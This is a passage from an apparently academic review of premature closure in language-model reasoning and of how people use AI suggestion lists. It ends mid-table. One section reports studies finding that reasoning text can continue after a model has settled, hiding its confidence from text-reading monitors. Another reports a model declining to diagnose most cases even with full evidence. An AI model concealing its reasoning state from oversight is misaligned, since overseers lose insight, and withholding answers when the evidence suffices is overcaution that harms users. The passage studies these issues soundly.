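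The paper names search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure as the dominant errors, but the direct evidence for that ranking is weak. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, read 1,008 chains of thought and found such reasoning errors in only 8.8%. The labels did not cover incomplete investigation, which the study measured separately. The drop in requests is better evidence that models stopped too soon, and suggests that a chain of thought can look sound even when the model fails to ask for what it needs.

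Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between what models know and how well they seek information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models tested, ranked the right diagnosis first in 69% of cases when it received all the information and in 35% when it had to ask for it. A language model used to classify the failures by cause attributed 291 of 738 to premature closure.

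In one example, a 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen. After questioning and examining him, the model gave pancreatitis a probability of 0.7, peptic ulcer 0.2 and gastritis 0.1. When blood tests showed very high levels of two pancreatic enzymes, the model raised pancreatitis to 1.0 and stopped. It had written that an ultrasound was also indicated but never ordered one. The man did have pancreatitis, but an ulcer in the duodenum had caused it by blocking the opening through which the pancreas drains.

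Chiu and colleagues class this as premature closure, but the evidence for pancreatitis was sufficient. In Croskerry's terms, the model satisficed. Listing several hypotheses did not prevent the error, even though the model had listed the ulcer second. Its probabilities summed to one, as if the man could have only one of the three conditions. Confirming pancreatitis therefore reduced the ulcer's probability to zero, when it should have led to a search for the cause of the pancreatitis. Chamberlin's geologists made the same mistake when they treated several causes of the Great Lakes basins as rivals. A model that rated each condition separately could have kept the ulcer at 0.2 or raised it.

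### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried rewards that give it one. The user chooses a confidence threshold *τ*. A right answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and "I don't know" earns 0. At *τ* = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. These are the scores from "Why Language Models Hallucinate" multiplied by 1 − *τ*. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *τ* on average, so it is again worth giving only when *p* exceeds *τ*.

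They trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning in four ways. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector, a copy of the model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct and withholds it if the estimate is too low. The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They trained and calibrated everything on TriviaQA, so NQ-Open tests whether the skill transfers.

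| Method | TriviaQA: reward | Answered | Wrong when answering | NQ-Open: reward | Answered | Wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | −0.14 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.28 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 0.01 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.02 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Untrained model, calibrated confidence | 0.02 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.03 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
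| Trained selector | 0.04 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.01 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful. On TriviaQA, however, even the best version scored lower than filtering the untrained model's answers by its calibrated confidence, while on NQ-Open it scored slightly higher. Results varied too much between training runs to establish differences among the four versions. The selector did best on both sets, but on NQ-Open it still scored below a system that never answers, partly because strict grading rejected some correct answers for their wording. After a partial review by hand, its score was still slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero.

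One difficulty is that training compares each reply's reward with the rewards of other replies to the same question. If all eight sampled replies are answers, a right one earns exactly one point more than a wrong one whatever the threshold *τ*, so the model can learn the penalty for a mistake only from groups in which it sometimes abstains. Terven and colleagues give this as a reason to study the variety of replies, but they do not claim that it explains their results.

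The threshold rule also assumes that the model must either answer or abstain. Suppose the model can instead order a test that would settle the question, with a penalty of *c* on the same scale. Waiting for the test and then answering correctly scores 1 − *τ* − *c*, which beats the expected score of an immediate answer whenever *c* is less than 1 − *p*. With tuberculosis at 0.90 and a threshold of 0.75, the model should answer under the abstention rule, but answering at once is still premature if a decisive test carries a penalty of only 0.02. A model trained only to abstain at the right times would therefore answer too early when it could get more evidence for a small penalty.

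### Never committing

A model can avoid every premature answer by never answering. When Feng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on their benchmark, it answered too early in only 11.3% of cases, the lowest rate of the five models compared. But it gave no diagnosis in 59.8% of cases, even after seeing all the evidence. Because unanswered cases counted as errors, its accuracy was 34.2%, the lowest of the five.

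Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the three models that had marked the turn at which the evidence became sufficient. It could evidently identify that turn when it had the whole sequence of findings, but it often waited past it when the findings came one at a time. Feng and colleagues therefore count both diagnoses made before the marked turn and delays after it, whereas a score for early diagnoses alone would have ranked this model first.

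They also built a system that decides separately what to propose and when to submit it. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis. A second call checks whether the findings favour it over its rivals and must copy out the passages that show this. A program then verifies that the passages occur in the patient's record, and the system submits the diagnosis only if every check succeeds. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8 left 8.4% of cases unanswered and its accuracy rose to 85.3%. Its rate of early answers fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from answering when the evidence sufficed. For Kimi-K2.6, the system cut early answers from 49.6% to 20.4% and raised accuracy from 60.2% to 78.0%.

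The system also looks up reference pages compiled from other case reports. A test on 200 cases examined whether these pages help more when they compare the candidate diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 67.0% of cases with ordinary pages chosen by keyword, and in 72.0% when the same pages included a note of which findings the candidate diagnoses share and which tell them apart. The other four models gained between 4 and 6 percentage points from the added note.

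## Premature closure inside a model's reasoning

Feng and colleagues' benchmark presents findings one at a time, so an answer that comes before the decisive finding is easy to spot. A model can also settle on an answer too soon while reasoning about a single prompt, which is harder to spot. For the patient who was coughing up blood, the model might write a page comparing tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis, even though it would have answered tuberculosis after the first line. Researchers test for this by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer.

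### Forced answering and the commitment point

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use forced answering in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They let the model write its full chain of thought, then split the chain into sentences. They then give the model the question with none of its reasoning, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on to the end. Each time, they end the reasoning with a marker and add the opening words of an answer, so the model has to complete the answer at once. The original chain stays the same, so one interruption can't affect the next.

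The result is one answer per checkpoint. The commitment point is the first checkpoint after which the leading answer never changes. If six checkpoints give tuberculosis, pneumonia, tuberculosis, pneumonia, pneumonia and pneumonia, the commitment point is the fourth. Researchers can identify it only once the chain is complete, because until then the answer could still change. Answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so Datta and colleagues repeat their analysis, counting a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences.

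A model can have an early commitment point and still be unsure. If it gives the three diagnoses 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at every checkpoint, the same diagnosis leads throughout, so its commitment point is the start, although it has ruled nothing out. The early answer can also be wrong, so *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the model can give the correct answer to an arithmetic problem at a checkpoint and whether the answer stays correct at every later one. It also discards replies in which the model keeps calculating instead of answering.

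### How early the leading answer settles

Datta and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models on four kinds of task. The table shows how often the answer a model gave without any reasoning stayed the same at every later checkpoint, ignoring brief flips.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
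| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |

For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of queries overall, and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Reasoning changed about three-quarters of the numeric answers but almost none of the tool choices. On three harder sets of questions, including the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, roughly 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

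Datta and colleagues regard much of this later reasoning as redundant, and they could cut about 500 tokens per query from Qwen3-4B's reasoning with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. But a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove the check was pointless.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice partway through its reasoning: forced answers, probes of its internal activity, and a monitor. The monitor was a second language model that read only the text so far and could reply that it showed no answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, forced answers and probes predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could.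 On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it continues after the model is already confident and doesn't reveal that confidence. To measure it, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the course of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell by only about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

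An early answer to a recall question isn't necessarily premature. A model that has learned what "New World Order" meant needs no more evidence after reading the question. Confidence can also be reversed. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe showed about 90% confidence in the answer that would have been right for Python 2, but at step 38 the model identified the version number, and both its text and the probe's reading changed.

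Forecasting is a better test, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its prediction. In July 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's answers with and without reasoning, sampling each ten times per question. The answer the model gave when forced to skip reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions unlike those in training. The questions were open-ended, so chance can't explain much of the agreement.

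Reasoning raised the probability of the leading candidate answer on about two-thirds of the questions. When the model's forced answer before reasoning was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning narrowed the range of answers, but the model's stated confidence stayed nearly the same. A user who samples only finished answers may therefore see fewer alternatives than the model had before reasoning.

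When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's candidates, which left few useful options to reason about in the cases that reasoning failed to correct. A smaller model from the same family was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the right answer, and about 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. The articles may simply have revealed the answer, but the result suggests that adding candidates could help such a model more than extra reasoning would. Forced answering can supply some of these candidates, since the probabilities behind a forced answer included plausible ones that never appeared in 50 sampled replies.

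An agent choosing an action may settle on it about halfway through its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preferred move. The probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the move the model gave when forced to answer had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The text still affected the choice, since the model's forced answer followed the reasoning from a different decision when Okcu and colleagues supplied it.

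Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, ran a broader test on nine open models, using seven sets of questions on mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science. They read the probability of the correct answer from the models' internal activity instead of forcing the models to answer. At 61.9% of steps, this reading and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer, and 58.0% of the mismatches they detected came after the internal reading had settled. But this method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is the case that matters most for premature closure.

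A diffusion language model can settle on its final answer before finishing the reasoning that appears above it, because it fills in the words of a text in varying order instead of from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that delaying the answer improved the accuracy of all three models it tested on mathematics. The benefit may be specific to the paper's set-up, because reserving a place for the answer made the models fill it in earlier.

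### When the early answer is a placeholder

Forced answering produces an answer even when the model has not settled on one. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (September 2026), using competition mathematics and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They interrupted each chain of reasoning at the same point with two differently worded requests for the answer. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. A model that had settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should give it under either wording.

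Asking a model for its answer repeatedly as it reasons doesn't solve the problem. On one question, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten checkpoints in a row before reaching the right one, 46. Across 684 chains, the first answer that two successive checkpoints agreed on was right 27.5% of the time, whereas the final answer was right 85.2% of the time. Half of these first agreements came in the first tenth of the reasoning. Successive checkpoints share most of their text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate chains.

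Two people also labelled 134 cases in which the checkpoints had agreed on a wrong answer. The model hadn't settled on any answer in 56.7% of these cases, the format of the request had distorted the reply in 18.7%, and the model had settled on the wrong value in only 24.6%.

The 27.5% figure is a strong argument against stopping a model as soon as its answers agree, but a weaker one against the commitment point, which ignores any answer the model later abandons. The effect of wording is a bigger problem for the commitment point, because a different request could move it. An early guess that happens to match the final answer also looks like an early decision, and with four options a random guess will match a quarter of the time. Mo and colleagues tested only competition mathematics, so it isn't known how much wording matters for recall questions or forecasts.

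Their results also show that the probability of an early answer can be more informative than its persistence. They tried 3,520 rules for stopping when answers agreed, and none met any of the three standards for accuracy and token savings set in advance. A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer, measured at natural breaks in the reasoning, met all three. For the standard with the tightest limit on lost accuracy, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 percentage points of accuracy. With an even higher confidence threshold, it saved 20.8% with no loss of accuracy.

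Sometimes a model's reasoning has no early answer to find. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) interrupted two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, while they worked on 200 school arithmetic problems.

| Accuracy when stopped | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| After step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| After step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| After step 3 | 27% | 14% |
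| At the end | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, each model already had the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved, so the models were evidently computing the answer as they wrote. This fits Datta and colleagues' low figures for numeric answers and suggests that early commitment depends largely on whether a model can answer without working through the problem. But Garcia's experiment covers only two small models and one kind of problem, and a larger model might do more of the arithmetic before writing anything.

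Garcia also showed how forced answers can mislead later in a chain. When a chain contained correct working but ended with a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so 1% of the time. A small model's forced answer may therefore be a copy of the last number in the text. Copying doesn't explain Okcu and colleagues' results, because the probability of the eventual move rose just as much when they cut the text off before it first mentioned that move as a choice.

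### Where the reasoning is heading

Another way to study a partial chain is to let the model finish it many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), using GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on seven tasks. They went through one reply word by word. At each position, they tried the likely alternatives, had the model complete the text repeatedly from each one, and counted the final answers.

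The counts sometimes changed abruptly at a single token. On one question that required combining several facts, the most common answer was correct (the actress Robin Tunney) until the 34th token. After that token, nearly every continuation gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Forking tokens, as Bigelow and colleagues call them, include spaces and punctuation marks as well as words that carry meaning. A model can therefore lose an alternative because of one randomly sampled token, without having found any evidence against it.

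Forced answering shows what a model would answer now, while resampling estimates what it would answer if it continued reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that the two can differ greatly. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong number as the correct answer. Answers forced immediately after this sentence were right only 32.2% of the time and repeated the wrong number 64.4% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the misleading sentence. Forced answering alone would have suggested that the sentence usually changed the model's final answer.

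Further reasoning rarely lost a right answer in these tests. At 379 points in its reasoning where the same model had the right answer, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379, all four new continuations kept the right answer.

Curves of accuracy against reasoning length can mislead too. Among the chains that the 1.5-billion-parameter model hadn't finished, the accuracy of forced answers fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains still running improved by 8.5 points, but chains on easier problems had finished and dropped out, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. Researchers need to follow the same chains from one checkpoint to the next to learn how reasoning changes answers.

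### The Martingale Score

A forced answer may improve steadily as the model works, as it did in the arithmetic problems, but the probability of a particular event shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a doctor gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40 and orders a test that is equally likely to come back positive or negative. If a positive result would raise the probability to 0.70, a negative one must lower it to 0.10, because the average has to be 0.40. A doctor who expected the probability to rise on average should have raised it already. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

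He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to move a belief further in the direction it already leaned. They take the change in belief, Δ*b*, and fit a straight line to many cases:

Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (earlier belief) + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope, *β*₁. A rational reasoner should score about zero. A positive score means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, and a negative score means the two tend to move closer together.

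Suppose a model considers four events, and its probabilities change as follows.

| Before | After | Change | Distance of "before" from its average (0.5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The average change is zero, so the slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared distances, or 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. If one event starts 0.1 higher than another, the gap between them grows by about 0.035.

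He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly the text favoured the claim, from 0 to 1. Combining the models, question types and three system prompts gave 54 set-ups for ordinary chains of thought, and 51 had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score measures the effect of one step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. Three steps at 0.10 would stretch the differences between beliefs by about a third, roughly as much as in the example.

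Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a special prompt. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Only DeepSeek R1 was trained with the long reinforcement learning for reasoning that is now common, and He and colleagues left a systematic study of such models for later. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

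### Entrenchment or a cautious first statement

A model whose first statement is merely too cautious also gets a positive score. In the example, the Martingale Score is 0.35 whether reasoning made the probabilities more accurate or less. If the four events happen 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time, the final probabilities are right, and reasoning has improved the expected Brier score by 0.00625. If they happen 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the first probabilities were right, and reasoning has worsened the expected Brier score by the same amount.

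So a positive score means that something is wrong with the first statement, the last one or the steps between them, but we can't tell which from the score alone. The opening lines of a chain of thought are often tentative, whatever probability the model would give if asked, and GPT-4o judged the beliefs from the text, so tentative wording could raise the score. Random errors in GPT-4o's judgments would lower it, because if a first statement was rated too high by chance, the next change would look like a fall. In the example, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first probabilities would lower the expected score from 0.35 to about 0.13.

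Outcomes can separate the two explanations. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. On He and colleagues' fitted line, a set-up with a score of zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 did worse. Excessive caution at the start wouldn't explain this, because correcting it should improve the final forecasts. The set-ups also differed in other ways, but the link remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt and question type. For the conference papers, they say their study doesn't demonstrate such a link, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy. Contested opinions had the highest average score for ordinary chains of thought, but that score is the hardest to interpret because there are no outcomes to check.

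### Comparing the whole set with the evidence

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) comes closest to measuring premature closure within a chain of thought. They took questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and measured the probability the model gave each option at the start and after each quarter of its reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began (0.285 against 0.268) but behind after the first quarter (0.266 against 0.285).

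Pan and colleagues also tested which answer the image supported by replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. At the end of the reasoning, the real image still raised the probability of the right option by 0.074 and of the wrong option by only 0.015. The model had followed its own text even though the image favoured the right answer. They examined only errors in this part of the study, so they can't say whether early commitment is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

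A fuller measurement would combine this approach with Feng and colleagues' benchmark, which marks the turn in each case when the evidence becomes sufficient. None of the studies described here has done this. After every finding, and at several points in the reasoning that follows it, the researchers would measure the probability the model gives to each diagnosis and to anything else. Suppose two models give the following probabilities for tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis and anything else, in that order.

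| Findings so far | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 4 (sufficient) | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 |

Tuberculosis is the leading diagnosis throughout, so both models reach their commitment point at the first finding. They also end with the same answer and confidence. Only the intermediate probabilities show that Model B had almost abandoned the other diagnoses before the evidence justified it.

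A single case can't prove that 0.95 was too high, since an early finding may justify a strong opinion. Over many cases, researchers could compare the leading diagnosis's average probability before the marked turn with how often that diagnosis was right. If it was right 60% of the time, an average of 0.95 after the third finding would mean the model closed too early and was overconfident by 0.35, while an average of 0.50 would mean it was too cautious by 0.10. The same comparison at the first and last checkpoints would show whether a positive Martingale Score came from caution at the start or from entrenchment later. A Brier score over all the entries would also test the probabilities given to the rival diagnoses.

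Given the objections to forced answering, the researchers should ask for the probabilities in at least two wordings and set aside checkpoints where the replies differ widely. They should also let the model finish its reasoning several times from each checkpoint, to see whether a diagnosis whose probability has dropped to 0.03 ever comes back. Both safeguards require more computation. With 26 findings per case, four checkpoints per finding, two wordings and four continuations, each case would need 208 forced replies and 416 continuations.

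Marking a turn works only when evidence arrives in pieces. An arithmetic problem provides all its information at the start, and the model still has to do the calculation. For such problems, researchers would have to mark the step where the working first determines the answer, and that step may come at different points in different solutions.

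## What people do with several answers instead of one

Even if a model reported tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis as possible diagnoses for exactly as long as the evidence warranted, the patient's care would still depend on how the doctor used the list. Researchers have tested how people use AI advice by presenting it in different forms and measuring how often people reach the right answer.

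### One wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

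Three other physicians graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The graders didn't know which group was which. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

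If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the flawed advice probably lost more. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

People also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to pick the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's choice. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by always accepting its answer.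 The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8% afterwards.

### Lists that shrink when the model is sure

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a list of possible answers helps people more when its length reflects the model's uncertainty. The researchers recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, a list whose length varies so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The researchers set that rate to match how often the lists of three contained the right answer. They didn't tell participants which answer the model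 thought most likely.

The last three columns of the table give the difference in average accuracy between two groups, in standard deviations.

| Task | Model's first answer right | Average length of conformal set | Three answers vs no help | Conformal set vs no help | Conformal set vs three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
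| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.3 difference for objects. On emotions, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of their advantage over lists of three answers seems to have come from leaving out alternatives when the model's confidence was high. This is good evidence for varying the length of a list, but weaker evidence that people benefit from seeing alternative answers.

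Cresswell and colleagues also tried a less efficient way of building the sets for the emotion task, which raised their average length from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but this drop could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of more than one point. When sets were the same length, people did about equally well under both methods, but the less efficient method produced fewer sets with only one answer.

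The model's first answer on emotions and names was right more often than people's answers, even when people had the model's help. Conformal sets also made people worse at recognizing some objects that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as they should have if they believed the stated rate at which it contained the correct answer. For objects, the stated rate was 94%, and participants chose from the set 95% of the time, compared with 97% for lists of three. But this doesn't mean that they rejected the set when it lacked the correct answer.

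### Long lists and unfamiliar images

Lists can get much longer when there are more possible answers. *ImageNet*, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people each labelled 16 of its images. A quarter of the people had no help, a quarter saw the classifier's top answer with its probability, a quarter saw the top ten with probabilities, and a quarter saw a conformal set ordered by confidence, without probabilities. The researchers distorted half the images with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which the classifier hadn't been calibrated for.

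The table shows what the displays contained for the 80 images in the experiment, 20 in each row.

| Images | Top answer right | Top ten include the right answer | Set includes the right answer | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
| Clear, hard | 45% | 95% | 90% | 30 |
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17 |
| Distorted, hard | 5% | 40% | 90% | 60 |

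The sets helped people with hard, unfamiliar images but not with easy ones, and the table suggests why. On easy images the top answer was always right, so the other entries could only distract. On hard, distorted images the top answer was nearly always wrong, and even the top ten usually missed the right label. A list of 60 labels is tedious to read, but it is much shorter than the full list of 1,000.

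The researchers defined an easy image as one the classifier did well on, so the result depends partly on how they sorted the images. It is still relevant to deciding when to show alternatives. Users don't know in advance which images are hard for the model, and a set of answers that grows with the model's uncertainty gives them some warning.

### Making people choose from the list

A list of answers helps less if people reject it when it contains the right one. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict system, which required people to choose from a conformal set, with a lenient one that also offered "Other". They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 noisy images, each in one of 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

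Under the strict system, a person's chance of being right is

chance that the list contains the right answer × chance of picking it from such a list.

Shorter lists are less likely to contain the right answer, but when they do, people usually pick it more often. Suppose long lists contain the right answer 98% of the time and people then pick it 86% of the time, so they are right 84% of the time overall. With medium lists the figures might be 93% and 94%, giving 87%, and with very short ones 85% and 98%, giving 83%. The medium lists would be best even though they miss the right answer more often than the long ones.

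The experiment confirmed that people picked the right answer more often from shorter lists that contained it, except when the images were easy. The strict system also outperformed the lenient one at every competitive setting. With the lenient system, people gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list more often than they found the right answer when it was missing. This doesn't fully explain the strict system's advantage, because people using that system can also pick a wrong answer from a list that contains the right one.

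"Other" serves the same purpose for the person as the remainder option does for the model. Offering it lowered average accuracy in the experiment, where the images resembled those used to calibrate the sets. But if a new disease was missing from a hospital model's training data, a doctor who could choose only from the model's list would be wrong about every patient who had it.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the strict approach to a series of decisions. They had 1,600 people play a game where a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. A trained AI agent scores each possible move from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the system offers only moves that score within a set margin of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. If three moves score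 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70 and the margin is 0.10, the player can choose either of the first two.

With the best margin, about 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the agent's. The reward falls by one for each tile that catches fire, so the first figure presumably means about 30% fewer tiles lost. The agent played much better than people did without help, so most of that gain came from ruling out bad moves. The 2.31% gain over the agent suggests that people could improve on its choices when it rated several moves nearly equal. Picking the best of many margins after seeing the results may exaggerate this smaller gain, though players with margins from 0.08 to 0.12 also did significantly better than the agent.

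The moves in this game are competing actions, and there need not be a single right one. The result therefore supports letting an AI narrow a person's choices, but we can infer little from it about whether people can weigh rival explanations of the same evidence.

### Probabilities beside the answers

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a conformal set doesn't show how credible each entry is. Suppose a system lists every diagnosis that gets at least 20% of a model's sampled answers. It would give a doctor the same list, tuberculosis and pneumonia, whether tuberculosis got 78% of the answers and pneumonia 22%, or the reverse.

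Hullman and colleagues also warn that people misread the coverage guarantee, an average over many cases, as the reliability of the particular set they see. Cresswell and colleagues invited this mistake in their emotion task by telling participants that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options shown. Participants who took this literally would have trusted long and short sets equally.

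Showing a probability for every option should solve the first problem. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. In the first, they divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten visual puzzles. One group had no help. The second saw only an AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it, or probabilities for all the options. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

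People without help were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation. That difference is large, but with groups of 20 it could still be due to chance.

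The second experiment used ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI again gave six right answers and four wrong ones. Eighty people took part, 20 for each row of the table.

| What people saw | Agreed with a right AI answer | Corrected a wrong AI answer | Overall accuracy |
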